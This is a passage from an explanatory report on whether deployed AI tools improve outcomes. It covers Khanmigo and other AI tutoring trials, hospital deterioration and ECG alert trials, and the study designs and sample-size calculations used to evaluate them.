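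The two studies also covered different students. Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gained less per hour, and everyone in the Tennessee sessions had started out behind. The fair comparison may therefore be a figure below 0.0047, in which case more of the Tennessee gain could be due to the AI. Oreopoulos and Low think that regular, supervised sessions made practice more productive, but their data cannot distinguish that effect from a benefit of the tutor.

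The benefit of Khan Academy varies widely between trials. The Overdeck Family Foundation describes an earlier trial in Arlington of a programme that coached teachers to use the site. The trial found no overall effect on maths scores, but a gain of about 0.12 SD in grades three to six and none in grades seven and eight. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports that supervised practice in India raised scores by almost half an SD in 31 weeks. The gain per additional hour was roughly three times that in Tennessee. The range is so wide that almost any result in Tennessee would have resembled some earlier result for Khan Academy.

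Oreopoulos and Low also compared students within the Khan Academy grades. Students who mastered more skills per week had higher test scores. Among students who had mastered the same number of skills, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better than those who chatted less. But if Khanmigo helps students master skills, comparing students with equal numbers of mastered skills will hide that benefit. Students may also chat more because they are struggling.

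### What students typed

The better reason to doubt that the tutor contributed much is how little students used it. The researchers matched 563 students' messages to Khanmigo in the second year with records of 100,017 exercise sessions, each lasting from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Although 96% of the students messaged the tutor at least once, the median student did so on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions in which the student made a mistake.

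| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Number or short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

One student asked for an essay on the history of pizza. The bare answers are harder to interpret, because Khanmigo asks students questions, and a student who replies "48" may have worked carefully to get there. Messages that contained a mathematical question or reasoning averaged about 24 per student over the school year, and heavy users sent a disproportionate share of them.

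The tutor could have contributed to the gain despite low use, because the gain was also small. If students consulted Khanmigo after 17% of their mistakes, and it worked as well as a human tutor each time, it would have produced very roughly 17% of the 0.3 SD gain from human tutoring. That is 0.05 SD, or most of the measured effect. The thin conversations make a contribution that large unlikely, but a smaller one would fit the data.

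### Khan Academy's assessment and redesign

Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. Tennessee's figure of 96% is much higher partly because students there practised in supervised sessions, and because a single message in a year counted as use.

"For a lot of students, it was a non-event," Khan said in an interview carried in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to a person who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help. In a later note, *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he wrote that the first version had not changed learning as much as many people had hoped. He rejected the conclusion that AI tutoring had failed, and said that students who engaged got the probing questions and support Khan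 Academy had intended.

The redesigned Khanmigo guides students through their assignments and offers help before they ask. It also prompts them to explain how they reached an answer and accounts for the skills they have already mastered. Khan Academy planned to give this version to all its partner districts in summer 2026, after the Tennessee trial had ended, so the trial cannot show whether it works better.

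In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. The full redesign changes much more than this. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for a more active tutor. In a second trial in the same district, such a tutor raised scores on one delayed test question by about three percentage points, a marginally significant result. Trials of AI tutoring in Sierra Leone and Taiwan had better results than the Khanmigo trial, so Khanmigo's small gain doesn't show how well AI tutors work in general.

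### An AI reading tutor and human helpers

Younger children with an AI reading tutor used it even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials that tested whether a human helper would increase use. In both, all the children had the same kind of AI tutor and were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. A randomly chosen group also had a helper, who talked with the children, encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

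| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 174 | 181 |
| Helpers | After-school staff | Middle school students |
| Weekly use without a helper | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Additional weekly use with a helper | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Effect of a helper on reading scores (95% interval) | −0.05 SD (−0.22 to 0.12) | −0.13 SD (−0.41 to 0.15) |

Without a helper, 39% of the children in District A and 47% in District B never used the tutor. Those who did tended to be better readers already, so the children with the most to gain from extra practice got the least. Helpers increased the number of stories children read by 71% in District A and 80% in District B, even though conversation took up about half of each session. The additional minute a week in District A could be due to chance, but the increase in District B is statistically significant.

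Reading scores did not improve, and the helpers added too little use of the tutor to expect that they would. A helper added about 22 minutes per child in District A and 98 minutes in District B over the whole programme, while the provider says that students typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the trials tested the helpers and cannot show whether the tutor teaches reading.

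Children at one school in District B came close to the recommended amount of use, averaging 18 minutes a week without a helper and 27 with one. Only 25 children took part there, too few to show whether those with helpers learned more. Their usage still suggests that very low use is not inevitable, and that a school's timetable and staff may matter as much as the software.

### Better practice, worse exam results

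Students can also use a tutor often and learn less. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of nearly a thousand maths students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, students worked through practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group could also use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints without revealing answers. A comparison group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam on the same concepts without any help.

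| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Judging by practice scores alone, the students without AI would seem to have learned least, but those who had used GPT Base did worst on the exam. Students who used GPT Tutor had by far the best practice scores, but those who had practised without AI did just as well on the exam.

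A student's score with a tool depends on both what the student knows and what the tool supplies. A student who can solve four out of ten practice problems alone and copies correct answers to three more scores seven, whether or not the student learned anything from copying. If copying replaces working out a solution, the practice score can rise while the student learns less. Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base often asked for solutions and copied them.

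Asking the students would not have revealed the problem. An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reported that students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less. Users of medical chatbots in the Oxford experiment were similarly positive about a tool that had not helped them.

Performance with a tool is sometimes the right thing to measure. A clinician in Nairobi who will have an AI assistant at every visit needs to treat patients well with it, and may never need to work without it. But schools teach maths so that students can use it later, including to check an AI's answer. The unaided exam is a much closer measure of that ability.

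The reason GPT Tutor did not improve exam results is less clear. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized it would not give them the answers. Bastani and colleagues' analysis of the conversations is evidence against this, since students with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. These students may have understood each hint at the time without learning to solve the next problem alone.

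The experiment took place in one school and covered about 15% of the maths curriculum. GPT-4 was much worse at maths than current models. PsyPost reports that GPT Base gave a correct answer 51% of the time, so wrong explanations may have caused some of the harm. A more accurate chatbot would remove that problem, but it would also give students more reason to copy its answers.

Using AI can also improve what people can later do without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and the gain persisted a week later. AI made little difference to the quality of the first essays. When everyone wrote without AI a week later, the students who had used it earlier wrote more relevant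 essays in a better style, and the improvement was larger among those who had used AI to explain concepts. The first essays therefore understated what students had learned from AI, unlike the practice scores in Turkey, which overstated it.

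## Deployed tools that did change outcomes

Some hospital alerts have been followed by fewer deaths, and some AI tutors have raised exam scores. A study that finds a benefit can be as misleading as one that finds no effect, for instance if it counts only some of the deaths.

### Heart tracings in Taiwan

*When medical AI is lifesaving* (Topol) reports that none of the 88 randomized trials of medical AI published by April 2024 had deaths as its main outcome. Most measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found a colon polyp. The first exception was a trial in Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that uses electrocardiograms, which are routine hospital recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate how likely a patient is to die.

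The trial included 39 physicians and 15,965 of their patients, from emergency departments and hospital wards. It randomly assigned each patient to an alert group or a control group. For patients in the alert group, the physician could see the model's report and received a warning message if the risk was high. The model also ran for the control group, but physicians saw its output only after the trial, according to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*. The group sizes below come from the team's conference abstract, Lin, Lin and Liu's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which deaths occur in two groups, and a ratio below 1 here means a lower rate in the alert group.

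| | With alerts | Without alerts | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% of 8,001 | 4.3% of 7,964 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Deaths within 90 days, high-risk patients | 16.0% of 709 | 23.0% of 688 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Deaths from heart disease, high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |

The overall interval only just excludes no effect, but most of the benefit was among high-risk patients, the only ones for whom physicians could receive alerts. The percentages imply about 54 fewer deaths with the alerts, about 45 of them among these patients. The death rate for all other patients was almost the same in both groups (roughly 2.4% and 2.5%), as one would expect if the alerts made the difference.

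Doctors gave the high-risk patients in the alert group more intensive care and more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms. They also ordered more heart ultrasounds and more blood tests for salts that affect the heartbeat. Chin Lin, who led the research, said doctors had identified more heart problems with the AI's help and treated them right away (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*).

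That can explain only part of the result. Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart disease fell by 2.2 percentage points, while deaths from all causes fell by 7. About two-thirds of the overall fall therefore came from other causes of death, a category that includes cancer and sepsis. Lin, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the precise mechanism is not yet known, and Topol considers this the trial's main limitation.

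Khera, a cardiologist who commented on the trial for Medical Xpress (2023), suggested that the benefit might have come from the extra time and testing, because closely watched patients tend to do better. If he is right, the model still helped by choosing whom to watch. But a simpler score based on age and vital signs might have chosen nearly as well, and no group in the trial received alerts from such a score.

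The same physicians also treated patients in both groups. If a warning drew a doctor's time, or the last intensive care bed, away from an equally sick patient without one, the trial would overstate the benefit of giving everyone the warnings. If doctors learned from the warnings what to look for in their other patients, the trial would understate it.

The added care raised costs. *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* reports average medical costs of $6,204 per patient with the alerts and $5,803 without them. The difference comes to about $59,500 for each death averted, though that figure is very uncertain. The researchers' institution has licensed the algorithm to the manufacturer Quanta Computer, and Lin, Liu and colleagues disclose that 13 of them may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

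*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports another randomized trial, this one of a similar tool that looked for hearts that pump out too little blood with each beat. The tool didn't change what doctors did. They ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients with the AI readings and 17.3% without them. Deaths were also about the same (4.3% and 4.5%), with a hazard ratio of 1.00. The confidence interval, 0.84 to 1.17, includes a benefit nearly as large as the main estimate in the first trial, so the two results don't contradict each other.

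### An early warning from nurses' records

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change much. The patient may look paler, or take longer to recover after being turned in bed. A worried nurse checks on the patient more often and writes down more than the rules require, but doctors may not notice this pattern in the record. The CONCERN Early Warning System uses machine learning to detect it. The software updates a green, yellow or red icon every hour on the list of patients that doctors and nurses see when they log in.

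Epic's first sepsis model seems to have picked up signs of clinicians' suspicions by accident. CONCERN is designed to use such signs to let the rest of the team know when one person is worried.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show the icon or not. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and covered 60,893 hospital stays. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

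| First event during the stay | Units with CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Other units (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |

The increase in transfers suggests the icon might have helped by getting patients to intensive care while treatment could still work. The trial found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or in readmissions within 30 days. Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% shorter average stay, although their averages of 6.6 and 7.2 days imply a reduction of about 9%.

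Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a 36% reduction in deaths with CONCERN, a large effect for a tool that displays a coloured icon. The crude death rates in NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, suggest a larger effect of one death avoided for every 250 patients. But 12 of the 37 units without CONCERN were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the 37 with it, and intensive care patients are more likely to die. The 36% figure is adjusted for time in intensive care. Applied to the 0.95% rate, it implies one death avoided for about every 300 patients.

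The adjusted figure counts a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there a week later is counted as a transfer. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it could have moved some deaths out of the count without preventing them. This cannot easily explain the whole result. At the other group's rates, the CONCERN group would have had 133 more deaths and about 60 fewer transfers. Even if all the patients in those extra transfers had died, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths.

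Patients also moved between units with and without the icon. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so the trial did not strictly compare patients as they were first assigned. If staff on a CONCERN ward sent a dying patient to an intensive care unit without the icon, the death would not count against CONCERN. Some transfers in the other direction would have had the opposite effect. Counting all deaths by the unit where each patient's stay began would avoid both problems. The trial is good evidence that the icon changed care and probably saved some lives, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than the interval suggests.

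### Automatic messages to response teams in New Jersey

Hospitals have rapid response teams, usually staffed by people with critical care experience, who come to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward deteriorates. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, software now alerts these teams using Epic's Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 0 to 100 based on vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. When a score reaches 60, the team receives a text message giving the main reason, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The hospitals chose to alert the team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse, partly to avoid delays.

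The study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced that the death rate among them fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Response teams were called in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

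An 18% reduction in the odds means about three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. The teams were called for about 12 more patients per 100, so if the extra visits explain the benefit, roughly one in four saved a life, which would be an extraordinary success rate. The messages may also have brought teams sooner to patients they would have seen anyway, without changing the number of visits.

This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. The health system was finishing its move to Epic's records software when it introduced the index across its hospitals in 2024. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* reports that the health system had also introduced a sepsis alert and a process for learning from patients' deaths. Any of these changes could have reduced mortality. As with the sepsis alert in San Diego, the group of patients counted may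 have changed too. For example, if nurses began checking vital signs more often, more patients with a brief abnormal reading would reach the threshold.

The researchers credit the whole program, including staff training and greater awareness, and the study's senior author attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm". The study therefore can't show whether the same teams would have done as well with a different score.

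*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reported a benefit from a Stanford intervention based on the same index. The non-randomized study of 9,938 patients found a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the share who needed a response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest. It counted response-team visits as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey more of these visits were part of the treatment. More visits can be a sign of better or worse care, depending on whether they come early enough to prevent something worse.

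### A risk display with no required response

The University of Virginia tested CoMET, a display that shows a patient's risk of deterioration and updates it every 15 minutes. It uses continuous heart and breathing signals, laboratory results and vital signs. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a randomized trial on an 85-bed cardiology floor. Every two months for 20 months, researchers would randomly choose again which groups of beds had the display.

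If a patient's score rose by two or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested, but did not require, that a nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor or nurse practitioner. Judging from earlier records, such a rise would occur two or three times a day on each ward, or about once every three shifts for each nurse, so staff were unlikely to be overwhelmed.

A display like this can help even when no response is required. Keim-Malpass and colleagues cite an earlier trial of more than 3,000 very small premature babies, in which showing a risk score based on heart rate reduced deaths by about 20%. There is also some evidence that the adult scores are accurate. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* describes a study of more than 10,400 patient visits in which the tool still predicted deterioration well during the COVID-19 pandemic, several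 years after it was developed.

The trial's main outcome is the number of hours, up to 21 days, before a patient dies or has another emergency, such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care. This makes a benefit harder to recognize. In the CONCERN trial, patients had more of these transfers and fewer deaths. A display that worked the same way might prevent deaths but show little improvement on this measure, because each early transfer would count as a failure.

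*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, by Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, reported the trial's findings in February 2026. The findings cannot show whether requiring a response matters, because no beds had both the display and a mandatory response. The comparison at the end of this section therefore uses PM-IMPACCT's design but not its findings.

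### Tutoring in Sierra Leone and Taiwan

A 2025 trial in Sierra Leone tested Gemini Guided Learning, a version of Google's chatbot that leads students through a problem step by step. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, was involved in the trial. The 1,763 students used the tutor in scheduled sessions led by a teacher, and the gain was 0.258 standard deviations.

The timetable and the teacher made students much less likely to ignore the tutor. But they also make it harder to tell what the AI contributed, as in the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, where scheduled sessions produced only a small gain. How much of the 0.258 SD is due to Gemini depends on what the other students were doing during the same time.

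In Taiwan, close to 800 high school students took a five-month online Python programming course with the same AI tutor, which was designed not to give away answers. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, according to The Hechinger Report. For the others, a separate algorithm chose each problem based on their earlier answers, how often they had revised their code and how they had talked to the tutor. The personalized order raised final exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations.

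This result shows that choosing the right next problem can add something to a chatbot's explanations. It doesn't show that the tutor itself helps, because both groups had the tutor. Angel Chung, who developed the system, argues that students often can't ask for the help they need because they don't know what they don't know. The algorithm chooses the next problem without their having to ask.

Students with the personalized order also practised for around an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the others. The researchers think greater engagement explains the better exam results. If so, the order of the problems may have worked mainly by getting students to practise longer, and a cheaper way of doing that might have worked too. The extra time is still a benefit of the software if students chose to spend it, but a school with fixed 30-minute sessions might see a smaller gain.

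The researchers described the improvement as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling, though Chung conceded that the conversion was imperfect. The students had also volunteered for the course, and many were highly motivated. Beginners gained more than those who already knew some Python, but a beginner who volunteers for an after-school course may be very different from a student who has fallen behind in a compulsory subject.

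### What the successful tools had in common

The hospital tools differed in how they reached staff and in what staff were expected to do.

| Tool | How often it called for attention | Who was to respond | What they could do | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram alert | Warnings for about 9% of patients | The physician, who chose what to do | Intensive care, heart tests and treatment | The same physicians without the AI's output |
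| CONCERN | An icon that never interrupted | Anyone on the team, with no new rules | Transfer to intensive care, among other things | Units with the same procedures but no icon |
| Deterioration Index | Text messages for scores of 60 or more | A response team | Examination and treatment at the bedside | The same hospitals at an earlier time |
| PM-IMPACCT | Two or three rises in score per ward per day | A nurse, under a guideline | Closer observation, tests or a call for help | Other beds on the same floor |

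Requiring clinicians to respond to warnings does not explain why these tools succeeded. CONCERN did not change the hospitals' rules for responding to deterioration, and the physicians in Taiwan decided for themselves how to treat the patients they were warned about. The response teams in New Jersey came closest to a required response, but more than 60% of high-risk stays after the change had no recorded call to a team. The New Jersey study is also the weakest of the three that reported benefits, because it was not randomized.

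Selective alerts have more support. In both Taiwan and New Jersey, about 23% of flagged patients died when staff received no alert. A modest improvement in the care of such patients can save many lives, and a trial of ordinary size can detect the effect. An alert that mostly flags patients who would have recovered anyway can help far less. CONCERN is a partial exception because its icon was on every patient's row, though most staff can easily ignore a green icon.

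Effective treatment also existed for at least some of the patients. An intensive care unit can support failing organs, and doctors can correct a dangerous heart rhythm. In all three studies with reported benefits, care increased, with records showing more intensive care in Taiwan, more transfers with CONCERN and more team visits in New Jersey. The trial of low ejection fraction found no such increase in care and no fewer deaths. More care is not enough, though, since staff also did more in SCREEN, where the evidence of fewer deaths depends on a difficult adjustment.

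The tutoring trials support a looser version of the same idea. A teacher's timetable in Sierra Leone and an algorithm in Taiwan both made the tutoring depend less on the student's initiative. The larger effect in Sierra Leone doesn't show that Gemini is the better tutor, because the Taiwanese students were compared with others who already had an AI tutor, a harder group to outperform than students without one.

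With so few studies, many explanations would fit. The tools differed in almost every respect, and no study randomly varied whether alerts were rare or whether staff had to respond to them. These cases were also selected because they reported benefits, and among many trials a few will find a benefit by chance. Taj and colleagues found only one randomized trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. This was the electrocardiogram trial, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was 0.99, just below the value of 1 that would mean no effect. It is sensible for hospitals to look for rare alerts and an effective treatment before buying a tool, but there is still little evidence that these features distinguish tools that succeed from tools that fail.

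## Which study designs reveal the gap

Much of the doubt about these tools comes from how researchers studied them. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the effect of acting on a prediction depends partly on how people and institutions respond. Common study designs differ in how much of that response they capture.

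| Design | Question it can answer | What it leaves open | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or stored-record validation | Are the model's answers right? | Whether anyone would use them or benefit | Medical exam questions; Epic's sepsis model at Michigan |
| Vignette study | Do people handle written cases better with the tool? | Whether real patients would benefit | The Oxford chatbot experiment; doctors using GPT-4 |
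| Silent running (live data, output hidden from staff) | How accurate and how early would the alerts be here? | How staff would respond | Epic's second sepsis model in Boston |
| Before-and-after study | Did outcomes change when the tool arrived? | Whether the tool caused the change | Sepsis alerts in San Diego; response teams in New Jersey |
| Regression discontinuity | Does a label help people close to the cut-off? | The effect on everyone else | Wisconsin's dropout warnings |
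| Individual randomization | Do people assigned to the tool do better? | Effects that spread through staff who treat both groups | Heart tracings in Taiwan |
| Cluster randomization | Does giving the tool to a clinician, ward or school grade help? | Small effects, unless there are many clusters | AI Consult in Kenya; CONCERN; Khanmigo |
| Stepped wedge | Do outcomes improve as the tool spreads, beyond the general trend? | The effect, if that trend is hard to estimate | SCREEN |
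| Alternating periods | Do outcomes differ when the tool is on and off? | Effects that build up slowly or persist after it is off | Crime maps in Los Angeles; reminders about sepsis care |

Cheaper designs are still useful because they can show early on that a tool has little chance of working. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford's hospital checked Epic's deterioration index on 6,232 stays before launching it. The hospital counted only predictions made 6 to 18 hours ahead, since a later warning would leave too little time to respond. Epic's own validation had no minimum lead time. The AUROC was 0.70. At the chosen threshold, one in five alerts was right, and the alerts caught only one in five emergencies, so even a perfect response to every alert would not have helped with the other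 four-fifths.

Better benchmarks would help too, but only with the first step. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test medical models on records of real treatments and what happened to the patients afterwards. A model that did well on such a test would be better at identifying which treatments work, but doctors could still ignore its advice.

### Switching a tool on and off every week

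Software is easy to switch on and off, so a trial can alternate between using it and not using it. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, by Leisman, Deng and colleagues, reports a year-long trial of this kind that began at one hospital in December 2020. The system monitored patients whom clinicians thought likely to have sepsis, and generated a reminder when part of the recommended care was close to its three-hour deadline. It sent these reminders to clinicians' pagers one week and to nobody the next.

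Among the 1,377 patients for whom the system generated a reminder, staff ordered all the recommended care in time for 29.6% in the weeks with pages and 21.1% in the other weeks, and delivered it in time for 22.7% and 17.1%, respectively. Mortality was 8.4% with pages and 8.3% without.

The trial had almost no chance of finding a difference in deaths. The pages led to timely care for 5.6 more patients per hundred. Even if timely care halved those patients' 8.3% risk of dying, overall mortality would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points (0.056 × 0.5 × 8.3). A rough interval for the difference in mortality runs from 3 percentage points lower to 3 points higher. Leisman and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered for deaths.

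Alternating weeks avoid the main problems of a before-and-after study, because winter, staff shortages and waves of COVID-19 affect both sets of weeks about equally. The design works less well if the tool changes people's habits. A doctor who starts checking deadlines during a week with pages may keep checking them the week after, which would make the pages look less useful than they are. A fixed schedule is also predictable. Patients entered this trial only when a clinician agreed that sepsis was likely, and clinicians who knew which week it was might have judged differently. The two groups were similar in size (670 and 707), which is mildly reassuring.

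### How many patients a trial needs

For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of the event without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 patients per group. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

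The starting rate matters just as much. Detecting a drop from 20% to 15%, a relative reduction of a quarter, takes only about 900 patients per group. This is one reason to test a tool on high-risk patients, like those in Taiwan whose heart tracings triggered warnings.

The formula assumes that patients are unrelated to each other, but two patients of the same clinician share that clinician's habits, so the second adds less information than a patient of someone else would. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, explain the usual correction, which is to multiply N by the design effect:

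design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The cluster size, m, is the number of patients per clinician. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if patients of the same clinician have outcomes no more alike than patients of different clinicians, and 1 if each clinician's patients all have the same outcome.

The Kenyan trial analysed 9,347 patients under 103 clinicians, or about 91 each. If we assume ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01, or about 1.9, so the trial had as much information as one with about 4,900 unrelated patients. *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* explains that researchers can also rearrange the formula to find the smallest difference a given sample can detect. For this sample, that difference is a fall of nearly half, from 2% to about 1.03%.

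| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Smallest detectable fall from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9,347 | to 1.27% (37% lower) |
| 0.005 | 1.4 | 6,500 | to 1.13% (43% lower) |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 4,900 | to 1.03% (49% lower) |
| 0.02 | 2.8 | 3,300 | to 0.85% (57% lower) |

Nobody knows ρ exactly before a trial, and it often remains uncertain afterward. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5. Their published interval is about a fifth wider than it would be if patients' outcomes were independent, which suggests a design effect of about 1.4, so a ρ of 0.01 is probably a little too high. Even with no clustering, the trial would have been more likely than not to miss a 25% reduction.

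More patients per clinician would not have helped much. With ρ at 0.01, doubling the patients each clinician saw would raise the effective sample from 4,900 to 6,700, while doubling the clinicians would raise it to 9,900. With 103 clinicians, the effective sample could not exceed 10,300 (103 / 0.01), however many patients they saw. Philadelphia's police trial had the same problem, because it had too few districts and extra days of patrol could not make up for that.

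Rare events are even harder to study. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. PATH, the trial's sponsor, hired two outside academics, who calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. The team decided not to extend the trial.

### Deciding in advance what is too small to matter

Before calculating a trial's sample size, researchers have to choose the difference they want to detect. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) say in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* that this difference should matter to patients, clinicians, funders or another group with a stake in the result. They also recommend reviewing earlier studies or asking experts to check whether it is realistic. They found that researchers in many trials seem to choose it for convenience or to fit the budget.

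One way to choose the effect a trial should be able to detect is to ask how large a benefit would justify the tool's cost. In an invented example, an AI assistant costs a clinic 50 cents per patient, including support and staff time, and the clinic would pay $100 to prevent one treatment failure. The tool is worth buying only if it prevents at least 5 failures per 1,000 patients (0.50 / 100), for instance by cutting the rate from 2% to 1.5%. With a design effect of 1.9, a trial would need about 41,000 patients to detect that benefit. If the tool had no effect, the trial would need about 47,000 patients to rule out a benefit of that size.

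The researchers can then commit to a rule before they see any results. If the whole confidence interval lies below 5 failures prevented per 1,000, the benefit is too small to matter. If the whole interval lies above 5, the tool is worth buying. Otherwise the question remains open. The Kenyan result would be open, because the interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more, with a best estimate of 5 fewer.

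A worthwhile benefit is harder to rule out when a tool is very cheap. Running the model in Kenya cost 4 cents per patient. If that were the only cost, preventing one failure in 2,500 patients would justify it, and a trial would need about seven million patients to detect an effect that small. Supporters of a cheap tool can therefore always say that a worthwhile benefit remains possible. They may be right, but they could say the same of a cheap tool that does nothing. Their argument also leaves out the time clinicians spend reading the advice and any harm from bad advice, both of which raise the benefit needed.

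### Hidden alerts and software without the AI

In several of these trials, the software also ran for the comparison group with its output hidden. The main advantage is that researchers can tell which patients in that group would have triggered an alert. Alerts can do little for the other patients, so including them in the analysis dilutes the effect.

A trial can need far fewer patients if it compares only those who trigger an alert, as the figures Arabi and colleagues used to plan SCREEN show. They hoped mortality among all ward patients would fall from 3.13% to 2.46%. Ignoring clustering, detecting that fall takes about 9,500 patients per group. If the whole benefit goes to the 18.3% of patients who trigger an alert, their mortality falls from 8.16% to about 4.5%. Detecting that takes about 690 alerted patients per group, who would come from about 3,800 ward patients.

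Comparing patients who triggered visible alerts with those who triggered hidden ones is fair only if showing the alert doesn't change who triggers it. It may have done so in SCREEN, where a smaller share of patients triggered visible alerts than hidden ones. The trial sensibly used deaths among all ward patients as its main outcome and analyzed the patients who triggered alerts separately.

Hiding alerts isolates the effect of showing them, but not the effect of the AI behind them. To measure the AI's effect, a trial needs a group with the same software and support but without the model. The Kenyan trial had such a group, because all the officers used the same electronic record and only the AI feature was switched off for half of them. The Tennessee trial needed a third group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The MetroHealth trial needed a third group in which a pharmacist used the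 old checklist, which would have to trigger about as many alerts as the model.

The same approach can measure what people contribute. Stanford planned to show the deterioration index to doctors on all six units at once, then add nurses one unit at a time. Adding the nurses in stages lets Holdsworth and colleagues estimate their contribution. The estimate for doctors alone depends on a before-and-after comparison, since all the doctors started together.

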